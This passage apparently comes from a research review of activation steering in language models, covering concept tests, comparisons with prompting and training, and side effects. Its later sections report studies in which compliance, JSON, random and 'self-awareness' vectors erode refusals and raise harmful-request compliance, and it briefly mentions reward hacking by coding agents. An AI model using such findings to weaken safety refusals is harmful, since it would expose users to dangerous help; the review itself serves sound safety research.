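A more serious gap is the lack of a trait score for text written without steering. Suppose unsteered text scores 0.50 for formality, text steered with v scores 0.52, and text steered with the altered vector scores 0.51. The two vectors look equivalent because neither has much effect. If the scores were 0.50, 0.90 and 0.89, the same small difference would be strong evidence that the addition left a powerful vector's effect intact. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but small differences between two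 steered conditions cannot show that. They also found two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 to be equivalent. Vectors that point in largely opposite directions could share an effective component, but they would also look equivalent if both were weak.

Their measurements of token scores do include a comparison with the unsteered model, and they show that adding a random vector changed the scores considerably. The table gives the distances between the sets of next-token scores in four of the ten cases. The last column is the distance that Pythagoras's theorem predicts from the two columns of figures before "Random vector in place of v", assuming that v and a random vector change the scores in unrelated ways.

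| Model and trait | Adding v | Adding the random vector to v | Random vector in place of v | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 | 153.0 |

Across all ten cases, the random addition moved the scores between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as the steering vector did. Replacing v with a random vector moved them further, because the replacement also removes v. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise this difference and take it as a sign that vectors at right angles to v are less disruptive than random ones. But in thousands of dimensions a random vector is already almost at right angles to v, so both tests use practically the same kind of vector. The prediction includes no special effect for right angles, and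 it comes within 7 percent of the measured distance in nine cases and within 15 percent in the other.

The experiments therefore show that adding a random vector can substantially change a model's scores with little change in a classifier's rating of one trait. This illustrates how little a trait score measures, but it doesn't show that the two vectors are interchangeable.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also list assumptions that would make a steering vector unique except for its length. These include sparsity, meaning that most of the vector's numbers are zero, and access to several settings in which the concept stays the same while accidental cues change. Researchers can arrange such settings.

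### The letter or its meaning

Gao and colleagues changed the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. Their main dataset, NormBank, describes a behaviour in a setting and classes it as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is taboo for an engineer and expected for a chef. The prompt listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. For each pair of classes, the researchers built a difference-in-means vector, such as one from taboo to expected, using activations at the last token before the answer.

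"Expected" was always C in these examples, so the difference could contain the idea that a behaviour is expected, the model's preparation to write "C", or both. No test with the same letters can separate them. Gao and colleagues therefore froze the vector and changed what the letters stood for, a method they call cross-encoding evaluation. If A now stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, a vector that carries the meaning should favour A over B. One that carries the old letters should still favour C over A. With Δs as the change that steering causes in a letter's log-likelihood, the two effects in this example are:

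meaning effect = Δs(A) − Δs(B)

letter effect = Δs(C) − Δs(A)

The next table shows these effects, minus those of matched random vectors, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and all three pairs of classes.

| What A, B and C stand for | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
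| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The letter effect was larger under every reassignment. A researcher who tested only the original letters would have reported a strong vector for social norms, with an effect far above that of the random control.

The vectors still seem to have carried some meaning. In the second and third rows, every class has a new letter. If steering had affected only the letters and left the third option midway between the other two, the meaning effect there would have been about −1.5, but the measured values are less negative.

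In a larger test, Gao and colleagues combined all six assignments with three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six row orders, giving 108 versions of each question. They treated C, Z and 3 as the same symbol position, regardless of row. The effects below are averages over the versions in which the model used the answer key correctly.

| Model | Effect of old symbol position | Meaning effect | Effect of old row |
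|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.55 | 2.20 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.02 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.35 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Meaning had a larger effect than symbol position in Qwen, while position had the larger effect in the other three models. The effect of position was much weaker with unfamiliar symbols. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3, so much of it probably comes from the letters themselves rather than from an abstract notion of "third". Gao and colleagues do not conclude that the models represent such a notion.

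Symbol position still had the larger average effect when the researchers kept only the 309 pairs that a model had answered correctly under all six assignments. Confusion over the new answer keys therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, although without steering the models classified only 47 to 51 percent of cases correctly on average, where guessing would give 33 percent.

### A small part does the work

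Gao and colleagues next looked for the part of the vector that produced the letter effect. For many training prompts, they calculated the gradient of the difference between two letters' scores. They found 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, that captured at least 90 percent of the gradients on separate prompts. They then split the vector into the part inside those dimensions and the part outside.

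| Part of the vector | Share of squared length | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 100% | 0.215 | 0.018 |
| Inside the letter dimensions | 15.4% | 0.207 | 0.011 |
| Outside them | 84.6% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

These effects are changes in probability, so they can't be compared with the log-likelihoods above. The smaller part kept 96.3 percent of the letter effect, and the larger part kept 1.0 percent. Scaling the larger part up to the length of the whole vector barely changed its effect.

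This is better evidence for inert parts than the tests with random additions, because the whole vector has a known effect and most of the vector contributes almost nothing to it. It is equally good evidence that the remaining part is specific. The larger part barely affects the choice between letters, but it might affect other outputs.

The researchers also produced the letter effect without any information about social norms. They averaged the gradients, scaled the result to the length of the steering vector and added it in place of that vector. This produced a letter effect of 0.417, almost twice that of the vector built from NormBank. A vector can therefore perform very well on the original test without containing the concept.

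A vector's effect also depends on where in the prompt its activations are taken. When Gao and colleagues took them at the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. The meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, so taking the activations before the letters appeared did not produce a strong vector for social norms.

### Where meaning won

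The result depends on the task. Gao and colleagues repeated the reassignments on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people judged bad, ok or good. There, the meaning effect was positive and larger than the letter effect in all five cases. The meaning effect ranged from 0.07 to 0.20, and the letter effect from −0.02 to 0.10.

The choice of layer may be another reason, besides the task. In three of the four models, the researchers steered at earlier layers for Social Chemistry 101 than for NormBank. They also varied the layer on NormBank. The letter effect was 0.065 halfway through the network, and the meaning effect was about twice as large. Three quarters of the way through, the letter effect was 0.215 and the meaning effect was slightly negative. Later layers are closer to the choice of the next token, so a vector from there is more likely to contain the answer's form.

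On MNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was larger on average than the meaning effect under all five reassignments. Qwen was again the exception, and its meaning effect was larger every time.

Building vectors more carefully can reduce the problem. Gao and colleagues built vectors under all six letter assignments and averaged them, so that the effects of the letters largely cancelled out. On NormBank, the effect of meaning then exceeded that of symbol position in Llama and Gemma as well as Qwen, while in Mistral the effect of position remained only slightly larger. Averaging reduced the vector's effect on the original test from 4.62 to 1.26, but increased it from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model had to complete the answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected". A developer relying on the original test would therefore have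 wrongly chosen the unaveraged vector.

The contrastive activation addition vectors of Panickssery and colleagues, built from questions with varied answer letters, held up better when the letters changed. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B in tests of the hallucination and refusal vectors in Llama 2, the effects stayed between 94 and 110 percent of their original size. But a vector that worked with new letters did not necessarily affect written answers. The refusal vector strongly increased the preference for refusing in multiple-choice questions, but it changed refusal in open-ended replies by only −0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sycophancy vector produced no gain on multiple-choice questions but a rise of 1.11 in open-ended replies. Three language models scored these replies, and their scores agreed closely with those of human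 raters on a sample of 180.

### One vector for four tasks

All these tests change the setting but keep the vector's size fixed. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to train a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different sizes. One task was writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

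These experiments test a version of the linear representation hypothesis that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah set out in 2024. The basic idea is that concepts correspond to directions. Olah's version adds two claims. The first is that a model represents two concepts together by adding their vectors, and the second is that a longer vector means more of the same concept, or more confidence in it. If both claims held for every vector that steers, Hewitt's results would be impossible.

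The best defence of the hypothesis is that it concerns the vectors a model writes for itself, and not every vector that a researcher could add. There is good reason to describe that writing as linear. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out, each neuron in a feed-forward network has one fixed output vector w, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation a:

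feed-forward result = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

A neuron is designed to add a scaled copy of its output vector to the model's internal state. Whether these vectors correspond to concepts has to be tested, and Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron's output rarely combines two unrelated concepts. They also selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the model's output, then used those neurons' output vectors for steering. The vectors worked about as well as trained methods, although nobody had optimised them for steering.

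Later layers can respond nonlinearly to an added vector, but their response to a modest push is often close to linear. Gao and colleagues predicted the effect of their vectors on the letter scores by multiplying the gradient by the size of the push. Their predictions explained 91 percent of the variance in the actual effects at a strength of 0.2 and 68 percent at 0.8, the strength used in their main tests.

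A linear model could in principle produce results like Hewitt's. Suppose three tasks and ordinary text each have a score, each vector adds a fixed amount to each score, and the model produces whichever of the four scores highest.

| Vector added | Ordinary text | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ordinary text |
| v₁ | 6 | 10 | 0 | 8 | Task 1 |
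| v₂ | 6 | 0 | 10 | 8 | Task 2 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 6 | 10 | 10 | 16 | Task 3 |

Every score here is exactly additive, but the sum of the vectors produces the third task. The highest-scoring task can also change as the vector grows, because a score that starts low and rises quickly will eventually overtake one that starts higher and rises slowly. This explanation is less convincing when the tasks are compatible. Negative sentiment can accompany many other properties, so it should remain visible as the vector grows, but Hewitt reports that each size steered towards only one task. Measuring whether the scores change in proportion to the vector's size would help decide between the two accounts.

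Either way, a vector that works doesn't necessarily stand for the concept it was built from. In the table, v₁ steers perfectly towards Task 1 but contains almost as much of Task 3. Hewitt's experiments are strong evidence against naming a vector after the one behaviour it produces at one size. They are much weaker evidence against the view that many of a model's own representations are roughly linear, which Hewitt accepts for some directions in some contexts. Gradient descent had thousands of numbers to adjust and only a few conditions to satisfy, so the fact that it found such vectors is little evidence of how common they are.

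For the same reason, the results do not show that a difference in means would behave this way. Hewitt rejects the idea that such vectors are more natural than trained ones, arguing that an average of high-dimensional activations is also an odd object, that trained vectors often steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it. Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison with whole-state patching offers part of a definition, that a natural edit has about the same effect as the difference between two real runs. Their difference-in-means patches came much closer to that standard than their patches trained with cross-entropy, but this does not show how a difference in means behaves when added at a large strength.

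A vector built from natural examples may also fail to stand for the intended concept. The NormBank vectors were ordinary averages over real descriptions of social behaviour and weren't trained to favour particular letters, but in three of the four models they still affected the letters more than the meaning.

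## How well does constant steering work compared with prompting and training?

A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour can write an instruction or train the model further, so steering is worth using only if it compares well with both. Constant steering, the simplest version, adds the same vector at the same strength for every input.

### What an average gain can hide

Researchers usually report the effect of steering as an average over many inputs, which doesn't show how many new failures steering causes. Suppose a model handles 50 of 100 inputs correctly. A vector that fixes 10 failures and causes none raises this to 60, but so does a vector that fixes 30 and causes 20 new ones.

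Tan, Chanin and colleagues found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that a steering vector's effect varied widely between inputs, and that for some inputs it was the opposite of the one intended.

The same steering can change the answer on some inputs and not others, partly because it affects later layers differently in different contexts. Even when the effect is equal, the answer changes only if the model was already close to switching. For example, if steering adds 2 to the wanted answer's score relative to the unwanted one's, an input that starts at −1 ends at +1 and its answer switches, while an input that starts at −5 only reaches −3 and keeps its original answer.

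How well steering works also depends on the examples used to compute the vector. A difference in means averages many individual differences, and if these point in different directions, the average will work better on some inputs than others. Steering tends to be more reliable when the individual differences agree closely and the two kinds of example are well separated along the vector.

### Steering and training on the same questions

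Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared steering, prompting and training on the same inputs. They selected 137 questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly from memory and, for each one, put a passage with a different answer in the prompt. The model succeeded if it gave the passage's answer and not the memorised one.

Their vector was the difference between the model's mean activations when it followed the passage and when it followed its memory. They trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights so that the model favours the better answer in each of many pairs. The 4,500 training pairs came from the same dataset as the test questions, which gave DPO an advantage. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported rates.

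| Method | Success rate | Questions out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.467 | 64 |
| Matched random vectors | 0.453 | 62 |
| Prompting | 0.555 | 76 |
| Steering, α = 20 | 0.569 | 78 |
| Steering, α = 30 | 0.584 | 80 |
| Prompting and steering | 0.606 | 83 |
| DPO | 0.759 | 104 |

At its best strength, steering recovered 40 percent of the gain from training:

(0.584 − 0.467) / (0.759 − 0.467) = 0.40

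This strength exceeded one of the researchers' limits on side effects. The largest strength that passed all their checks, α = 20, recovered 35 percent.

Gupta and Gupta also counted the questions that steering helped or hurt at two strengths. At α = 20, it helped 14 questions (10.2 percent) and hurt none. At α = 25, it helped 16 (11.7 percent) and hurt 2 (1.5 percent). The net gain was 14 questions both times, so the average would not show that the stronger steering had started to break good answers. More often, steering failed by having no effect. Of the 73 questions on which the unsteered model failed, 59 still failed at α = 20.

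Steering more strongly did not close the gap, since the success rate fell to 0.562 at α = 40. Yet the trained model seems to rely on the same direction. When Gupta and Gupta subtracted the original vector from the DPO model's activations, the success rate was 0.425, compared with 0.701 for random vectors. Training may have taught the model to use the direction more on the inputs that need it, which a constant vector cannot do. It may also have changed other parts of the computation.

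The prompting method presented the passage as a statement by someone named Bob and asked for the answer in Bob's opinion. Steering did about as well, answering only two more questions correctly. Combining the two methods answered seven more correctly than prompting alone, but this difference was not statistically significant.

How researchers count answers can distort such comparisons. A common score divides the number of answers that follow the passage by the number that follow either the passage or memory. This leaves out answers that follow neither, which steering can make more common. When Gupta and Gupta counted every question in a set fixed before steering, one estimated effect changed from −0.040 to −0.162. Their automatic scoring, which checks whether the text contains the answer's words, also agreed less well with a language-model judge on steered answers than on trained models'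 answers. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the large gap between steering and DPO.

### The AxBench ranking

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *AxBench*. They tested a dozen methods on two Google chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and steered each model at two layers. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from published descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features.

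Another language model wrote 72 responses that included each concept, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary responses as training data. They then gave the steered model ten general instructions per concept. They chose the best of 14 strengths on five of the instructions and scored the method on the other five. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, c, relevance to the instruction, r, and fluency, f. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

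score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, even for a fluent answer that is full of references to the bridge but ignores the question. The table shows average steering scores and, for some methods, how well they detect a concept in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
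| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

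Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and most steering vectors did much worse. The probe is another example of how detecting a concept doesn't guarantee control over it, since it detected concepts almost as well as any method but barely steered the model.

AxBench is a limited guide to safeguards. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that its concepts are often very narrow and that its test instructions were not designed around the concepts they test. In addition, AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept to an answer, whereas a safeguard usually has to remove a behaviour.

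### How later methods narrowed the gap

Constant steering has improved on AxBench since then. Heyman and Vandeputte began by measuring how a prompt changes activations over the course of an answer. The prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, so a constant vector pushes too little in some places and too much elsewhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

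new activation = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × z

z is the steering vector, and w and b set its strength at each token. The researchers trained all three so that the steered activations would match the model's activations under a prompt. They also trained constant vectors towards the same target, which shows how much of the improvement comes from varying the strength. The table gives AxBench scores for edits at layer 20 of each model or at every layer.

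| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Constant, difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Constant, trained to match a prompt, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Constant, trained to match a prompt, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Varying by token, trained to match a prompt, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

In the larger model, a better vector almost tripled the score of constant steering at one layer, and adding vectors at every layer brought the score close to that of prompting. Most of the original gap between steering and prompting therefore came from the choice of vector and the number of layers. In the smaller model, constant steering at every layer beat prompting. Varying the strength by token raised the scores in both models further, and steering then beat prompting in the larger model too, although the smaller model's steered answers were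 noticeably less relevant to the instruction than its prompted answers.

Constant steering was much less effective for formatting instructions. Across four models, a constant vector at one layer produced the requested format in 11 to 19 percent of cases, compared with 7 to 12 percent without steering and 62 to 86 percent with a prompt. The researchers fixed the strength at 1 in this test, so tuning it might have helped. Although a vector did little alone, combining one with the prompt raised success by 6 to 16 percentage points over the prompt alone, with a small loss of coherence.

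Steering with sparse autoencoders has also improved. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to the topic tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA but remained behind prompting. The procedure kept only features that matched a tag well and seemed likely to affect the output, so the result may not extend to every concept a developer needs.

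### Where to find a good vector

Difference in means may score low on AxBench partly because of where its activations come from. The method averages activations over the tokens of examples whose responses contain the concept but whose instructions do not ask for it. Ye and colleagues got the weakest results from a similar source, answers that already display the behaviour. They did not test their vectors on AxBench, so this explanation is a conjecture.

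Ye and colleagues argue that steering vectors work best when built from activations just before the model produces the behaviour. They tested this on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. Once the model has written "small" in reply to "big", it has finished the task, and vectors from activations that included the answer steered far worse than vectors from just before it. A style, however, has to be kept up throughout an answer, so averaging activations over a prompt and its answer worked fairly well for the main set of behaviours, with 42.6 percent success. Removing the component that these vectors shared with the pre-answer direction cut success by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

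Activations from just before an answer also contain unrelated information about the question and the format. Ye and colleagues used a method they call tail subtraction to remove it. One of their prompts asks for sentences about dogs, gives examples, and ends with a final question and the unfinished answer "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They subtracted the activation for the final question and unfinished answer alone from the activation for the full prompt. Compared with an ordinary difference in means, this raised average success from 60.1 to 86.3 percent in Gemma, from 34.8 to 54.6 percent in Llama and from 58.4 to 72.5 percent in Qwen. These are the best results over many layers and strengths, so a developer who must choose one combination in advance should expect lower success.

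A closely controlled contrast also worked well in a recent attempt to improve a small model's mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B to stop it from getting stuck in loops. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended on the current activation. Astra built the direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, which worked substantially better than building it from Qwen's own attempts at solving problems.

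A developer may not need labelled contrasting examples or training to get a useful steering vector. Shone and Dunlap tested neuron output vectors, in work Shone did as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that they rivalled trained vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using automated descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the tokens they promoted. A companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to predict what the vector will do. Neuron vectors could match other steering methods and still work less well than a good prompt.

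### Choosing between a vector and a prompt

A steering vector takes up no space in the model's context. The prompts that *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) used on AxBench averaged 93 tokens per concept, which is small for one instruction but adds up for a system that needs many.

Steering also adds no instructions that a user could tell the model to ignore, whereas a prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte mention this weakness of prompts, but they did not test whether steering resists such attacks better. It may not, because a user's text still affects the activations. In the work on refusal described earlier, text that got past a model's refusals also lowered the projection onto the refusal direction. If steering raises that projection by 3 and an attack lowers it by 5, it ends up 2 below where it started.

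A prompt works better than steering when the instruction contains details that vary. For example, a single vector for "sections" cannot specify whether to include two or three. Prompts can also state exceptions and conditions, and in coding agents a written specification rivalled steering at reducing reward hacking. Writing a prompt requires no training examples, no search over layers and strengths, and no access to the model's activations. Companies that offer a model only through an online service usually do not provide that access.

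For a developer with that access, the most useful baseline is the best prompt they can write, tested with and without the vector. Comparing steering only with an unprompted model can make it look valuable even when a one-sentence instruction would have worked as well.

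## What else does a steering vector change?

A steering vector enters the residual stream, which every later layer reads, so it can affect much more than the behaviour a developer wants to change. One cause is overlap with other directions. Suppose later layers read some other property from the projection onto a direction w. Adding αv changes that projection by:

change in w · h = α(w · v)

The change is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. With v = (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) from the three-number example and w = (0, 0, 1), steering at a strength of 3 raises the other property by 1. Even directions at right angles can interfere, because later layers mix them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) therefore uses a more general approximation. A small edit changes the value of a later feature by about α times the dot product of v and that feature's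 gradient, so a vector that lines up with many gradients changes many features.

The size of the push is another cause, because a large push can take activations off-manifold and damage the model's work in general.

There is evidence for both overlap and general damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. Because the effect depended on the vector's sign, it points to overlap rather than general damage. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found that the harder models were pushed, the worse they predicted ordinary text, largely regardless of the behaviour. The rank correlation between the size of the push and the loss was 0.82, where 1 means the rankings agree exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

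### Steering within a limit on lost ability

If stronger steering costs more, a developer can decide how much loss to accept and look for the largest change in behaviour within that limit. Raj calls the resulting set of trade-offs a behaviour-capability frontier. The study applied contrastive activation addition to seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour up and down gave 56 cases. Each went through four steps:

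1. Build the vector from one set of questions.
2. On a second set, choose the layer where steering has the largest combined effect in the two directions.
3. At that layer, choose the strength with the largest effect that keeps losses within the limit on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations).
4. Freeze the layer and strength, then test both behaviour and ability on new questions.

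The limit on accuracy loss was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. It applied to the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, so a steering strength qualified only if a larger loss was unlikely on every test. If no strength qualified, the model stayed unsteered.

| Permitted loss | Cases with a qualifying strength | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
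| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the tightest limit on lost ability, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the behaviour.

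Some of the failures at 1 point are probably statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. On a test of 1,500 questions, an edit that corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others leaves accuracy unchanged, but the confidence interval for the change still extends more than a point below zero. A developer who wants to guarantee that the loss is very small therefore needs a very large test.

Raj also tested whether the angle between two behaviour directions predicts interference, by steering each behaviour and measuring the other six at seven depths in each model. Each steering vector was a fifth as long as a typical activation. Over 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the change in the other behaviour was 0.29. When Raj compared only absolute values, the correlation fell to 0.04. The angle therefore weakly predicts whether another behaviour will rise or fall, and barely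 predicts by how much.

Depth mattered more, with average interference of 0.036 at about 42 percent of the way through the network and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. In three of the four models, steering also worked best near the 42 percent mark, so moving the edit elsewhere to avoid interference would probably lose some of the intended effect.

### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

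A general ability test would not reveal whether a model has become more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested for this change using two vectors that a developer might add to make a product more useful. They built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening words of a refusal and of a helpful answer, and a formatting vector from 400 instructions with and without a request for JSON, a structured data format.

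They then gave three chat models 400 plainly worded harmful requests. Both vectors increased the share of harmful answers in every model. The table shows two of the six combinations.

| Model and vector | Intended effect | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, compliance | Refusals of harmless requests fell from 2% to 0% | Rose from 2% to 38.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | Valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% | Rose from 0% to 11.5% |

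Llama 3 had almost no unnecessary refusals to remove, so steering raised its helpfulness by only 2 percentage points, while its compliance with harmful requests rose by 36.5 points. The steered models also complied more often with prompts written to get past their safeguards.

The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so its effect on harmful requests is not very surprising, even though the training data were harmless. The JSON vector is harder to explain. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model may refuse when a harmfulness score w · h is high enough, and steering changes that score to w · h + α(w · v). Suppose a request scores 3 and the model refuses above 2. A vector with an overlap w · v of only −0.15 lowers the score to 1.5 at a strength α of 10, so the model answers.

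They also found that steering changed the next-token probabilities most at the first few tokens of a reply. This fits the idea that the opening largely determines whether the model refuses, since a reply that begins as a JSON object is unlikely to turn into a refusal. Their evidence from activations is weaker. Steering moved about 60 percent of harmful prompts to the "harmless" side of a two-dimensional map, but the mapping method distorts distances.

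Even random vectors can weaken refusal. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,000 random vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, each three quarters as long as an average activation. Without steering, the model answered none of 100 harmful requests. With a random vector, it answered 4.6 percent on average, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. Qwen2.5-7B answered 3.8 percent with random vectors half as long as an average activation. Steering Llama with sparse-autoencoder features for harmless concepts also gave an average of 4.6 percent, and 817 of the 1,000 features tested produced at least one harmful answer. These rates are lower than those in the table above, but the models, strengths and requests differ, so the gap does not isolate the effect of a vector's content.

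Korznikov and colleagues counted nonsense as safe, which matters when comparing results. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature reduced refusal rates to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. A model that writes gibberish also does not refuse, so readers cannot tell from the refusal rate alone whether a model is compliant or broken.

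Some unrelated vectors do much more harm than random vectors do on average. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) covers six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a vector for "self-awareness" raised compliance with harmful requests from 4 to 42 percent. A gate that leaves harmful requests unsteered might prevent some of this. Xiong and colleagues also report early success with a vector built from both harmless and harmful requests, which stayed useful while weakening refusal less.

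### Forecasting side effects

Testing every vector against every behaviour takes a lot of computation, so developers would like to predict which behaviours to test. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, first measured the side effects they wanted to forecast. They chose 67 behaviours, from empathy to minimal code changes, and found vectors that reliably steered 47 to 52 of them in each of three models. For each vector, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths that kept the text coherent. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

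Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions in a small control. About 64 percent of the variance followed one pattern, in which vectors made answers either more elaborate or more terse. A developer should therefore expect many vectors to change how much the model writes.

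Side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. Cosine similarity cannot predict this asymmetry because it is the same for two vectors in either order.

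A two-number example shows how the asymmetry can arise. Suppose the thoroughness vector is (1, 0) and the disclosure vector is (0, 1). Later layers produce thoroughness in proportion to the first number minus the second, and disclosure in proportion to their sum.

| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Disclosure (0, 1) | −1 | +1 |

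Both vectors do what their names suggest, and they are at right angles, but one raises the other behaviour and the other lowers it. Ong and colleagues therefore use different vectors for steering a behaviour and for reading it:

predicted side effect = r · (Wv)

Here v is the steering vector, r is a probe for the other behaviour at a later layer, and W is a matrix that estimates how a change at the edited layer appears at the later one. Fitting W and the probes took fewer than 2,100 unsteered answers per model, whereas measuring all the side effects took about 128,000 steered ones.

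For behaviours that the probes could read reliably, the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Repeating the measurement would give a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, so the forecast misses most of the predictable variation. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast gave the right sign in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity gave the right sign in 66 to 75 percent of its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in any model. The forecast's main practical advantage is that it also covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

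The size of a side effect depends mainly on the behaviour affected, since some behaviours change easily under almost any vector. When Ong and colleagues ranked behaviours by their average sensitivity to other vectors, 42 to 54 percent of the top five were among the most strongly affected, compared with 25 to 34 percent for the forecast. A developer can use the sensitivity ranking only after measuring many other vectors in the same model.

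Duan asked a similar question about 300 sparse-autoencoder features in each of four models. Statistics available before steering, such as how closely other features crowd around a feature's direction, predicted how consistent the effects of steering that feature would be and how widely they would spread. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2 Small, but in Pythia 70M the feature's direct effect on token scores best predicted spread, so a developer would have to fit the predictor again for each model.

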